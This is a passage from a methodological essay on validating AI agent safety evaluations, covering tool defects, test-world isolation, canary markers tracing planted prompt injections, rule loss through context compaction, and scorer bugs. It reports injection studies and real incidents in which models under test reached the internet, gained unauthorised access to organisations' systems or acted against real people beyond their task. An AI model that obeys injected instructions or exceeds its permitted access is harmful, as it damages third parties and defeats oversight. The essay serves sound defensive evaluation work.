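- **The ordinary task is possible.** The test world must support the tools that the task requires. Otherwise the agent might stop at a "file not found" error before it reached the instruction, and its failure might count against the model or the defence.

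These checks compare parts of the scenario file with one another, so they run in moments and need no model. But they depend on what the file declares, so a scenario can pass every check even if the agent then doesn't open a document it needs to read for the job. This happened in 2 of Llama's 43 attacks. Shaw also assumes that the tools work correctly.

### Tools that do not match their documentation

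That assumption fails in some well-known benchmarks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares tools' documentation with their behaviour. Its clearest case is MedAgentBench, in which agents work with simulated patient records. When an agent tries to write to a record, it receives a message that its request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no code performs the write. The MedAgentBench paper describes this deliberate simplification, but nothing that the agent reads mentions it. The grader for writing tasks relies on the same message, so the published success rates show whether agents composed the right request, not whether any record changed.

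The office agent's log could have the same fault. If the log tool returns "OK" but saves nothing, it will still pass any check that covers only its reply.

For three of their four benchmarks, Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote a contract for each tool, a list of testable statements mostly quoted from the tool's documentation. They checked the fourth, MedAgentBench, by hand. To test a contract, a program builds a fresh test world, calls the tool and compares snapshots of the world's state from before and after the call. τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs, has a tool that adds mobile data and, according to its documentation, requires an active phone line. When the program called this tool on a suspended line, the tool added 40 GB, billed the customer $80 and reported success, because a programmer had disabled the code that enforced the rule.

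The researchers confirmed seven defects across 34 tools in four benchmarks. They chose some of these tools because they already suspected them, so 7 in 34 is not an estimate of how common such defects are. For AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, they checked all 25 tools that change the test world, and at least 5 did not work as documented. One was supposed to email an invitation to a new member of a chat workspace but never used the email address.

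A tool defect affects a score only if a run triggers it. None of the τ²-bench reference solutions that the researchers replayed bought data for a suspended line. The researchers then altered 1,120 solutions so that the line was suspended before the purchase and active again afterwards. The benchmark gave every altered solution full marks with the faulty tool and failed them all after the researchers repaired it. The experiment shows that the benchmark can reward a forbidden purchase, but it did not measure how often real agents make one.

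These automatic checks find only the faults that their test calls trigger. When Bellibatlu and colleagues planted defects, their program missed most of them. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract covered the defect but no test call exposed it. They had found seven of their eight original problems by reading source code, so evaluators should read the code of the few tools a result depends on. The program also gives a separate verdict, "untestable", to statements it cannot assess. On τ²-bench, 96 of 180 statements received this verdict, and counting them as passes would have made the check itself pass vacuously on those statements.

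Other projects test their tools while building the test world. *HERA* (2026), which concerns agents that should sometimes decline to act, calls tools with valid and invalid inputs, then checks for unintended writes and for partial changes left by failed calls. *EnvScaler* (2026) has a language model compare the state before and after a call and return "pass", "warning" or "fail". The language model can judge effects that no rule covers, but its verdict is less predictable than a comparison of snapshots.

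### Assertions for the office agent

*Gym-Anything* (2026), a method for turning ordinary software into test worlds, uses an eleven-item checklist of simple assertions. Among other things, the application must be running, the agent's user account must be able to write to the output folders, no results may remain from earlier runs, and the main operations must work. An environment enters the collection only if it passes every item. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, instead combines its checks into a weighted score and accepts tasks that score above 80 out of 100. A weighted score suits qualities that come in degrees, such as difficulty. But high scores on other checks cannot make up for a missing vendor's note, so each of the office assertions below must pass.

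| Assertion | Test before the run | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's note is at its address | Open it with the agent's file tool and compare the whole text, including the last line | After the run, confirm that the note is still there and unchanged |
| The policy is in the agent's context | Build the first request to the model and find both rules in it | During the run, look for the rules in every later request |
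| The mail tool delivers | Email a colleague and find the message in her mailbox | After the run, send and find another message |
| The log is writable | Write an entry with the log tool and read it back from the stored log | After the run, write and read another entry |
| The forbidden act is possible | Send invented customer records to the outside address and find them in the mailbox copy that the scorer reads | After the run, send and find them again |
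| Nothing remains from the last run | Compare the files, mailboxes and log with a clean snapshot | Compare them again before every run |
| The versions are the planned ones | Compare fingerprints of the task files, policy and tool code with the recorded ones | During the run, record the model name that comes with each reply |

Most of these tests use a service and look for its effect, because a file's presence is weak evidence that the service works. A log file can exist while the log tool writes to a different one, and a mail server can be running with settings that reject every outside address. *Gym-Anything* requires data files to exist and not be empty, but a vendor's note with the wrong text would pass that test. *SWE-Residual* (2026) studies how coding agents continue another agent's unfinished work, and its validation covers more. After restoring a saved environment, the researchers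 confirm that the harness can connect to it, that the agent can run commands and that the original verifier can run. If the task depends on a virtual machine, they also check that the machine and its services still work.

The tests should use the agent's own account and tools. An administrator may be able to open a folder that the agent cannot, so a test run from an administrator's account could find the note even though the agent would never see it. If the agent has to fetch the policy with a tool, the policy needs a different test. Before the run, evaluators can confirm only that the tool returns the right text, because the agent has not yet decided whether to request it.

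Performing the forbidden act as a test creates the event that the scorer counts. If the test message stays in the mailbox, the harness may report that the agent sent an outside email when it did not. Evaluators can avoid this by running the test in a disposable copy of the test world and then building a fresh one for the agent. The test result applies to the fresh world only if the set-up script gives the same result each time. A checking agent in *STAGE-Claw* verifies this by building the environment twice from a clean state and comparing snapshots of the files, calendars, reminders, notes and email.

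Leftover state can change a count in either direction. If a log entry survives from the first run, an agent that writes nothing in the second run appears to have followed the logging rule. If an earlier agent deleted the vendor's note, later agents have nothing to resist. Shaw's harness prevents this by giving every scenario its own mailbox, files and tables. Ge and colleagues abort a build if its container holds unexpected files or the building software does not start normally.

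Pinning versions guards against slower changes. *HERA* stores the initial state, tool definitions and tool code under one version. For each run, Shaw's harness saves a manifest listing the model, the defence, a fingerprint of the test suite, the code and package versions, and the time. If a count of 0 becomes 5 a month later, evaluators can use these records to see what else changed. However, a provider may change a hosted model without renaming it, so a matching name is weak evidence that the model is the same.

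A pre-flight check tests the environment only at the moment it runs. If the mail server passes every test and then fails after run 40, runs 41 to 100 will contain no outside emails, whatever the agent tries. If the evaluators repeat the delivery test after each run, they will know that run 41 is the first doubtful one and can record it and all later runs as "no result". They could still miss a short failure in the middle of a run, so the harness should also save any error that a service returns while the agent is working.

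### Replaying recorded runs through a gate

Some test worlds contain a gate, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and blocks calls that break the rules. The office company might use one to block emails that contain customer records. If the gate also blocks ordinary emails, the agent will commit few violations and do little work.

Static checks can find some faulty gates. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written policies into rules for a gate. One policy for an online shop required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model's rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no agent could have served a customer or broken a rule. The paper's compiler catches such deadlocks by comparing each rule with the list of tools and the arguments they accept.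 When the researchers switched off all static checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

Other rules are well formed but misstate the policy. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The language model produced a rule against sending a request while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed every static check because the tool and its arguments exist.

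Yu and colleagues caught it with a behavioural pre-flight. They took transcripts of an agent that had worked without a gate, kept the runs that the benchmark had scored as successful, and passed each recorded tool call through the new gate. They counted the refusals separately for every combination of rule and tool. A good rule should rarely refuse calls in successful runs, so the researchers flag any combination that refuses at least 90% of them. The telecom rule refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%) but none of the 44 calls to a tool for reactivating phone lines, so the researchers could drop it for payment requests and keep it for phone lines. Replaying the calls required no language model, because the gate applies fixed rules.

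This one catch came from a telecom rule set that the researchers used during development. In the airline and retail rule sets they evaluated, nothing reached the 90% threshold, and the highest rate was 5 refusals in 6 calls. One combination had no calls in successful runs, so they reported it as unobserved rather than as a pass.

A rule can have a high refusal rate and still be right. Under a strict reading of the retail policy's rule on confirmation, 52 of 239 successful runs without the gate contained a violation, so a gate should have refused some of their calls. A wrong rule can also go unflagged, as happened with an airline rule that wrongly refused four attempts to change only the cabin in successful runs. The replay also continues with the recorded conversation after a refusal, whereas a live agent could try something else. The method is best at finding rules that forbid a routine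 part of the job. The office evaluators could use it by passing emails from earlier, attack-free runs through the company's mail filter.

### Isolation as an assertion

Isolation differs from the office assertions because it mostly requires that no route exist from the test world to real systems. In 2026, several organisations discovered that agents had reached real systems during tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. The review found six runs, across three incidents, in which a model reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and neither Anthropic nor its partner knew. According to EconoTimes'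 *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), the partner's chief executive later told Bloomberg that the isolation controls were not configured for the tests. Anthropic concluded that carefully validating every internet access path before the evaluations, along with live monitoring, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

The Greek news site InfoCom reported in *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) that Meta confirmed a similar testing error in August. The article covers an open letter whose 499 signatories want organisations to disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet by default.

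Nobody had run a check on the statement "you have no internet access", and it was false. This also made the models' behaviour harder to interpret, since a model that believes every system is simulated may act differently from one that knows some are real. Anthropic at first judged the incidents to be closer to a failure of the harness and its operation than a failure of the models' alignment. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributed them to two flaws in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It still held that the false statement had contributed.

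Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside evaluators of models with reduced cyber safeguards to block every connection except the one to the model's own interface, unless the test needs internet access, and to verify this before every evaluation. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "you should not access the internet", because these still apply if the network turns out to be open. Evaluators should also confirm that the task can be solved. An impossible task can distort the measurement, and agents that face one often look for other ways to complete it, which may take them outside the test and affect other people.

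An isolation check can pass even when the network is open. If the office evaluators try to contact an outside server from the test world and fail, the network may be closed or the server may be down. They need a server of their own that answers the same request from an ordinary machine, and they need to repeat the test for each kind of connection, because a network that blocks web pages may still let email through. The agent must be able to send records to the outside address, yet nothing may leave the test world. A mail server that accepts mail for any address and stores all of it locally meets both requirements.

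Even a sound check before the start cannot rule out a route out of the environment that an agent opens later. Anthropic contrasted its own incidents, in which the route was already open, with an earlier one at OpenAI, in which models broke out of an isolated environment. Checking for isolation is also wrong for tests that deliberately allow internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents access to match the tools of a real attacker, and in a small number of runs they took action against real people that went beyond their task. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then resumed most of its evaluation work after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring. Anthropic has also added a monitor that blocks a tool call if the model appears to be trying to escape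 or has unexpectedly gained internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person.

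## Canaries: showing that the stimulus reached the agent

A pre-flight check can confirm that the vendor's note is in the test world when a run begins, but not that the agent later reads it. To check that, evaluators can plant a canary in the note, a unique marker that they can look for further along the channel. In the office example, the canary could be an invented reference number, VN-48213-QK, beside the instruction to send customer records. If the number appears in the text that the harness sends to the model, that part of the note reached the model.

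The marker has to be unique, because a match proves nothing if the order list contains the same number. Using a new number for each run also helps. If the results of run 60 contain the number from run 59, the harness has mixed up its files.

### Other meanings of "canary"

The word "canary" comes from the caged birds that miners carried to warn them of poisonous gas, and it has several meanings in software. Benchmark authors put a unique string in their test files so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training data. A canary release is a new version of a program that a company first gives to a small share of its users. Security teams plant fake passwords that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, and treat any use of one as a sign of a break-in. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) describes a similar alarm for a collection of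 documents that a model searches. The operator hides strings in the collection, and a program checks the model's output for them, because a match suggests that someone is copying the documents.

Some studies plant a canary as a secret and score whether the model leaks it. *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* (2026) plants fake credentials and counts any full or partial disclosure of them as unsafe. *ContextLeak* (2025) uses planted strings to audit methods meant to keep the examples in a prompt private. *Just Fine-tune Twice* (2022) inserts canaries into training data and reports their "exposure", a score for how easily someone could extract them from the trained model. That score is unrelated to exposure in an agent evaluation, where the canary only shows whether the stimulus reached the agent, and its arrival is neither good nor bad behaviour.

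### The last place the marker appears

Evaluators can search for the marker in the vendor's file, the result that the file tool returns, the exact request that the harness sends to the model, the agent's output, and the text that the scorer reads. They can then look for a break just after the last place where the marker appears.

| Last place the marker appears | What to investigate |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | The set-up script, which may have written the wrong note or none |
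| The vendor's file | Whether the agent opened the file, and whether the file tool returned all of it |
| The tool result | Whether the harness shortened or dropped the result before it built the next request |
| The request to the model | Often nothing, since the agent may have had no reason to copy the marker |
| The agent's output | The mail server and the copying of the mailbox |
| The scorer's input | The scorer and the summary script, if the count is still zero |

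A search can miss a marker that is present. Request logs may store attachments and unusual characters in encoded form, so the evaluators need to decode these before searching. A file tool that returns a document in pages can split the marker across two pages, so the search has to join neighbouring pages.

When the agent behaves well, the first canary normally appears no further along the channel than the request. To trace the rest of the channel, the evaluators need a second canary in whatever the agent might leak, such as an invented customer with an unusual name. When the scripted control emails the customer records, this name should appear in the call to the mail tool, then in the copy of the mailbox and then in the scorer's input.

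In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) traced a token through a pair of agents. The first agent read a web page with a malicious instruction and wrote a summary to a shared memory. The second agent read the memory and could send a report by email. Each instruction contained a unique token, and the harness searched every tool call for it. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat, the token went from the page to an outgoing report in 8 of 8 runs. With GPT-5-mini, it entered the memory in 3 of 20 runs and reached an outgoing report in all three. With two Claude models, it appeared in the web tool's result in all 40 runs but never entered the memory.

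A count of outgoing reports would have been zero for the Claude pairs, without showing where the attack stopped. If the instruction disappeared along with the token, the second agent had nothing to resist, so the zero is no evidence of how it would have responded. Wang also tried pairs in which another model wrote the memory. These pilot runs suggested that Claude's protection when writing memory does not extend to reading it, but three runs per combination is weak evidence.

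Wang's method tracks the token, not the instruction. If a summary dropped the token but kept the request to email an attacker, the second agent could obey and the harness would record nothing. The harness also counts an attack as successful when the token appears in any outgoing message, so it would wrongly count a warning to a supervisor that quoted the malicious text. Wang reports 100% exposure across "764 attacked runs", but 256 of these were clean controls, so the figure can cover at most 508. The figure also refers to tokens in tool results, which doesn't confirm that they were in the request sent to the model.

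### Delivered, in context, and used

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) measured how often agents stop before they reach a planted instruction, depending on its position. Each of the 20 tasks normally took three tool calls, and Rashidi planted a malicious instruction in the output of one tool, at positions from first to fifth. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, with 20 runs at each position.

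| Position of the instruction | Agent obeyed | Agent made enough tool calls to reach it but did not obey | Agent stopped before reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

From the second position on, most runs ended before the agent reached the instruction, so the fall in the attack's success rate from 60% to 0% does not show that the agents became more resistant. In one task, the user asked about the week's meetings. The agent checked the calendar and answered, so it never called the contacts tool that held the instruction. An agent could reach positions 4 and 5 only by making more calls than any normal task required. Raising the turn limit made no difference, because the agents had already finished.

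Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed no instruction at any position. In 9 of the 20 runs at the first position, it called no tools, so it could not have seen the instruction. In the other 11, it made at least one call and did not obey. The 0% obedience rate therefore combines runs in which the model resisted the instruction with runs in which it never saw one.

Rashidi inferred exposure from the number of tool calls, without checking what the calls returned. If an agent made three calls, Rashidi counted it as having reached an instruction at position 3. This method fails when an agent calls tools out of order, and in one run the agent obeyed an instruction at position 3 after fewer than three calls. Rashidi also found a bug that had left the instruction out of the tool's output at five combinations of task and position. Counting calls cannot reveal such a bug, but searching the tool results for a marker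 placed in the instruction would have revealed it. Shaw could count 41 exposures in 43 attacks because the corrected harness saves what each tool returns.

In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked the planted content itself. DeepSeek Harness runs agents but does not score them. The researchers ran it 14,560 times with malicious instructions in 16 kinds of content, including web pages, spreadsheets and chat messages. Most of the instructions demanded an action, such as a money transfer. Simulated tools recorded these actions without carrying them out.

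A rule-based judge found that the attack succeeded fully in 5.6% of runs and partly in 2.0%. The agent explicitly refused in 68.4%. In another 21.6%, the planted content reached the model but the run met neither criterion for success. (The remaining 2.4% have no separate description.)

The exposure rate was higher than 21.6%. Agents that carried out the attack had presumably received it, which brings the total to about 29%. Many of the agents that refused must also have received it, but Ying and colleagues do not report how many, so the exposure rate could be anywhere between 29% and nearly 100%. The 21.6% does show that exposure without a completed attack was common, but not whether the attack failed because the agent ignored the instruction, misunderstood it, or tried to follow it and failed.

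One of the results reported by Ying and colleagues could well be a failure of delivery. Their attack succeeded in 116 of 455 runs when they hid instructions in invisible Unicode characters inside files, but in none of 455 runs when they delivered the same kind of attack as plain text. They point out that replacing a real file with plain text can remove the processing that determines whether an instruction reaches the model. But they don't report how often the agent was exposed to each kind of content, so the zero could also mean that the agent saw the plain-text version and resisted it.

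Even when the content is certainly in the request, the agent might not use it. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran agents many times from the exposure state, which they define as the agent's context at the first step that contains the injected tool output. In banking tasks where repeated runs had different outcomes, the agent discussed the injection early in its reasoning in most of the runs where it obeyed and in nearly half of those where it resisted. A mention of the injection is therefore good evidence that the agent read it, but poor evidence of what the agent will do.

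It is harder to tell whether an agent saw the stimulus when it doesn't mention it in its reasoning. In one of Jia and colleagues' runs, the agent never mentioned the injected text or a password in the first half of its reasoning. It then followed the injected instruction to change the account password, and did so again in all four continuations from the halfway point. Evaluators who relied on the reasoning to detect exposure would have thought at the halfway point that the agent had not seen the instruction.

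### Instructions that disappear after delivery

A stimulus can also be lost after it enters the context, most simply when the harness truncates a long text to fit a limit. If the harness removed the last page of the vendor's note, where the instruction is, a marker on the first page would survive even though the instruction was gone. Evaluators can detect this by putting the marker right beside the instruction, or a different marker at each end of the text.

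Long-running agents also lose text through compaction. *Slipstream* (2026) describes how the agent pauses, a language model summarises the work so far, and the summary replaces the original context. Agent software often compacts the context well before it is full, so evaluators cannot assume that only very long runs are affected.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested how compaction affects whether agents follow rules. Each scenario began with one of nine rules, such as a company's ban on outside email. A long series of ordinary tasks followed, and then a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. None of the seven models broke a rule with the full context, but after compaction they did so in 30% of runs.

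Chen then checked whether the summary still contained the rule. In 405 runs with five of the models, some of which also included an attack on the summary, the violation rate was 0% when the rule was present and 38% when it was missing. An experiment with GLM-5.1 supports the same explanation. The model violated the rule in 60% of runs with a summary that omitted it, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. It also committed no violations in a long context without compaction, so length alone does not explain the violations. The 30% figure is not an estimate for agents in ordinary use, because Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries and looser limits preserved more rules.

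Compaction could raise or lower the office agent's counts. If the summary drops the policy, the agent may send more outside emails and log fewer lookups. If it drops the vendor's note, the agent no longer sees the text it was supposed to resist, so it may send fewer outside emails. The evaluators should therefore search every request for both markers, especially the request just before the agent sends its email.

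Either the marker or the rule can also survive without the other. Chen judged survival with both a language model and a simple keyword search, and the two methods agreed in only 83% of the episodes that both covered. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which plants markers to trace agents to their owners, found that rewording can destroy an exact match while preserving the meaning. Markers reached the agent less often when a language model extracted the text of web pages, but each of the eight markers shown, out of 30, still reached the agent in more than 60% of cases.

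*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build. A marker in the task description might therefore survive compaction even if the prohibition that matters does not. After compaction, it is safer to search for the rule itself, and to read the summary if an exact search finds nothing.

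### Canary instructions

A canary instruction is a harmless rule added to an instruction file to check that the file is still in the agent's context. For example, an office policy might tell the agent to begin every summary with "Blue ledger". If the phrase appears, the agent has probably received the policy. This check doesn't require access to the model's requests, so it is useful to people who use an agent through a finished product.

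If the phrase is missing, though, either the file did not load or the agent did not follow it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, describes how both can happen. After a compaction, the software rereads the main instruction file from disk, but it reloads instruction files in subfolders only when the agent reads files they apply to, and instructions given only in the conversation are lost. Even when the main file loads, the agent may not follow a rule in it, because the software supplies the file as context and does not enforce it.

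Some arithmetic shows how misleading a missing phrase can be. Suppose that the policy fails to load in 2% of runs, and that the agent writes the phrase in 95% of the runs where it does load and in none of the others. The probability that the policy was absent, given that the phrase is missing, is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.29.$$

In about seven out of ten runs where the phrase is missing, the agent had the policy but left out the phrase. If the policy failed to load in 30% of all runs, the probability that a missing phrase meant a failed load would rise to 0.90. The evaluators can measure how often the agent includes the phrase when it has the policy, assumed here to be 95%, by running the agent with the policy confirmed in every request. The evaluators should not borrow this figure from another model or task, because there seems to be little published evidence on how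 reliably agents follow such phrases.

The security tools Vigil and Rebuff use a related check. They add a canary word to a model's secret instructions and raise an alarm if the word appears in a reply. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) reports that their default versions detected none of the leaks in its attacks. According to the paper, the models did not treat the word as part of their instructions, so they revealed the instructions without it.

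The phrase can also mislead when it is present. After a compaction removes the policy, the agent may keep writing "Blue ledger" because it sees the phrase in its own earlier summaries. And an agent that follows a harmless rule may not follow a burdensome one. When Ying and colleagues tested malicious instructions, attacks that asked only for a particular string in the answer succeeded in 35.7% of runs, according to a language-model judge, compared with 2.5% for those that required an action. The string attacks made up under a tenth of the runs but more than half of the full successes.

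If the phrase is missing from a reply, evaluators with access to the requests can check whether the policy was in the request, and so whether the agent disobeyed it or never received it. They need to know where the agent software puts its instructions, which *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports for two coding agents. Claude Code inserts its file into a user message directly after the system prompt. Codex CLI also uses a user message, with a heading that names the project. Both combine the user's general instructions and the project's instructions in one message, so each file needs its own marker.

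### A visible marker or a silent log

Canaries can change the behaviour being tested. An agent that finds a string such as CANARY-7F3A in a vendor's note may identify the note as a possible trap and behave better than it would in a real attack. Wang's tokens all began with "SECRET", which might have made some models less likely to copy them into a summary. A required phrase is more intrusive because it gives the agent an extra task and a reason to pay attention to the policy file.

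Passive logging avoids this problem because the agent sees nothing unusual. The harness saves each request exactly as it is sent to the model, and the evaluators search the saved text for the note's own words. Jia and colleagues used a stricter check when they replayed their runs. Their software rebuilt the prompt and stopped unless it matched the logged one byte for byte. The same comparison would catch a log that omits part of the request.

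A log of requests may not show exactly what the model received, because some providers can shorten a conversation on their servers after the request has left the harness. A log may also contain private data, and users of a finished product often have no access to one. Logging should still be the default for most evaluations. If the note's wording is too ordinary to search for, the evaluators can add a marker that looks like normal business text, such as the invented reference number.

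They can then measure the marker's effect by running the same task with and without it, changing nothing else. Suppose a susceptible model obeys the note in 90 of 100 runs without the marker and in 60 of 100 with it. The marker has made the model more cautious, and the evaluators need a less conspicuous one. Small differences are harder to detect. With 100 runs in each group and rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is

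$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.07,$$

so a gap of less than about 14 percentage points could be due to chance.

Evaluators learn little from the comparison if the agent never obeys the note, with or without the marker, because any caution the marker adds cannot lower a count that is already zero. They would have to test the marker on a more susceptible model, or on a behaviour the agent shows more often, and the result still might not apply to the original agent. If they can log the requests, they can avoid this problem by leaving the marker out of the scored runs.

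## Testing the scorer and what it reads

A canary can show that a leaked customer name reached the scorer's input, but the scorer must still turn that input into the right verdict. Evaluators seldom test whether it does. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Junjie Chen (2026; not the Chen who studied compaction) suggests that this is because people treat a benchmark's scoring function as the definition of success rather than as software that might have bugs. Such bugs are rarely visible in the results, because evaluators would be relying on the faulty scorer to reveal them.

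A scorer can score a leak as 0 because it misjudges good evidence, or because it correctly judges evidence that is incomplete or out of date.

### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, evaluators give the scorer a run whose correct verdict they already know. The two simplest cases are an agent that does nothing, which must not get credit, and a reference solution, which must get credit.

τ-bench's airline section failed the do-nothing test in 2025, when Zhu and colleagues gave it an agent that returned nothing. The researchers also found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them.

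They separate two conditions that a sound benchmark has to meet. Outcome validity means that a passing score indicates a completed task. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to repair, lacked it because a wrong repair could pass the tests. Task validity means that only an agent with the ability under test can complete the task. The airline section lacked this because the right response to an impossible request was to leave the database alone, which the empty agent did without knowing any of the rules about tickets. The task itself needed changing, since a better scorer would not have helped.

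Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, ran both tests before any agent started work. They gave teams of coding agents ten software projects, each with an unfinished starter program and a hidden reference version. In every project, they kept an acceptance test only if the starter failed it and the reference passed it. If a test breaks this rule, their software rejects the project and reports which test failed the rule and why. In one project, which had five groups of seven tests, the starter passed none and the reference passed all 35.

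A scorer can pass both tests and still accept half-finished work. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, looked for this in 105 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Most tasks have six segments, each with its own automatic checks. The researchers replayed the reference solutions with one part changed and counted how often the checks failed, as they should:

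| Change to the reference solution | Checks failed as they should |
|---|---|
| Checks run before the segment's work | 601 of 602 |
| Key step of the segment removed | 598 of 604 |
| One required event removed, such as a restart | 158 of 165 |
| Previous segment skipped | 462 of 501 |
| Key step removed, then the next segment's checks run after its work | 421 of 500 |

The key step is one where the usual method fails in that particular environment. Huang and colleagues did not count a crashed check script as a detected failure. The detection rate was nearly perfect in the first row, the do-nothing test. The rates are lower in the last two rows, but a pass there may mean that the later segment depended less on the earlier one than its designer intended, not that the scorer made a mistake.

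Safety scorers need a different set of known answers, because an agent can obey a prohibition by doing nothing. An office agent that never starts work sends no customer records to anyone, and the scorer correctly reports 0. Evaluators therefore have to prepare runs that contain the violation in several forms, along with harmless runs that resemble it.

| Prepared run | Leaks to report | Logging rule |
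|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | 0 | Did not apply |
| It looks up five customers, logs all five and emails the summary to the colleague | 0 | Followed |
| It also emails the customer list outside, in the body of the message | 1 | Followed |
| It emails the list outside as a spreadsheet | 1 | Followed |
| It asks the outside address about a delivery date | 0 | Followed |
| It tells the colleague that it logged every lookup, but logged none | 0 | Broken |
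| It logs four lookups out of five | 0 | Broken |

A scorer that searches only message bodies would get the spreadsheet case wrong. One that counts every outside email would get the delivery question wrong, much as the harness that Shaw audited counted attacks by tool name alone. The first run had no lookup to log, so a scorer that can output only "followed" or "broken" must score it wrongly.

Zhu and colleagues' checklist suggests further cases. If a scorer searches for a phrase, it should detect "not" in front of the phrase, and it should not credit an agent that lists every possible answer. If it compares the final state with an expected one, it should accept every state that a successful agent could reach, and also check the parts of the state that the agent should have left alone.

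Evaluators can give prepared runs directly to the scorer, without a model or a mail server, so scoring a table of them takes seconds. Unlike a positive control, this does not test the rest of the channel.

### A scorer that changed what it graded

Some scorers give the right score but damage what they are grading. Chen found an example in τ-bench, where the agent changes orders or flights in a database. The scorer compares the final database with the one the reference solution would have produced, and checks that the agent's replies contain certain strings. To produce the reference database, it has to carry out the reference actions, which it does in the database it is grading.

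Chen wrote eight checks for scorers of this kind. Five are invariants, which must hold whatever the task:

- Calling the scorer does not change the state it grades.
- Two calls on the same test world give the same verdict and leave the same state.
- The verdict does not depend on the order in which the harness scores the runs.
- If the scorer hits an error part-way through, it restores the state and passes the error on.
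- After the session ends, the test world still holds the state that the agent left, and nothing has added further actions to the record.

The other three are known-answer controls:

- The scorer must fail an agent that accomplishes nothing, and also one that says the required words without making the required changes.
- It must pass the reference solution.
- It must accept an alternative spelling of a required output if the benchmark allows it.

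The last invariant exposes the fault in τ-bench's scoring function, which resets the database, runs the reference solution on it, records the result and does not restore the agent's version. The fault does not affect the scores from τ-bench's own runner, because the function takes a fingerprint of the agent's database before the reset, and the runner uses the resulting verdict without reading the database again.

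Chen's harness, however, scored each run separately after the session ended. By then the database held the reference solution's state, so the harness compared the reference solution with itself. An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check. Chen describes this as an integration failure, because the benchmark caused the side effect and Chen's own harness read the database a second time.

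Chen could not repeat the archive's 4,320 runs because the provider might have changed the models, so Chen replayed every recorded tool call in a clean database and compared the final state with the expected one. Two results suggest that the replay was faithful. All 33,402 tool replies matched the recorded ones character for character, and 137 runs that had never gone through the faulty code kept their original verdicts. Database passes fell from 4,194 to 2,883. Overall success, which also depends on the agent's replies, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. On that overall measure, 1,244 runs lost a pass and none gained one, as one would expect if the harness had been reading the reference solution's state.

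The correction also changed the comparison between models, since it lowered one agent's score by 24.0 percentage points and another's by 33.6. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place, at 98.0%, to third, 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus. Its original lead was only 0.28 points, well within the noise, and the corrected top two are also too close to separate. With 30 tasks and a single provider, the figures are weak evidence about the models. But they show that a scoring fault can affect agents unequally, so evaluators can't assume that correcting it will leave the ranking unchanged.

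The same fault could produce a false zero in a safety test. Suppose the office scorer works out what a correct mailbox looks like by running a reference solution in the agent's own mailbox, and the harness counts outside emails afterwards. The reference solution sends no customer records outside, so the count is 0 whatever the agent sent.

Two of Chen's checks would catch this with little extra work. One is to score the same finished run twice, and the other is to compare the state before and after scoring. Du and colleagues built the second check into their harness, which fingerprints the agents' code before and after scoring and raises an error if the fingerprints differ.

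### Breaking the scorer on purpose

Chen's eight checks might themselves have missed faults. To find out, Chen used fault injection, which here meant deliberately putting bugs into the scorer. Programmers have long used the same method on test suites, where it is called mutation testing. They put a small bug into a working program and see whether any test fails. If none does, the tests have a gap.

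The injected faults fall into seven classes. A faulty scorer may leave the database changed, restore it only when no error occurs, or restore it but not the agent's recorded actions. It may also give verdicts that depend on scoring order, pass every run, ignore the database, or require an exact match of wording. Chen wrote 21 variants of these faults and tried each on τ-bench's retail section, its airline section and a small artificial benchmark, for a total of 63 combinations.

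Changing a line of code doesn't always change what a program does, so Chen ran a separate set of probes, which distinguished the faulty scorer from a correct one in 57 of the 63 combinations. The eight checks detected 54 of these 57. Including the 6 unresolved combinations, the checks detected 56 of 63. They raised no false alarm on the repaired scorer.

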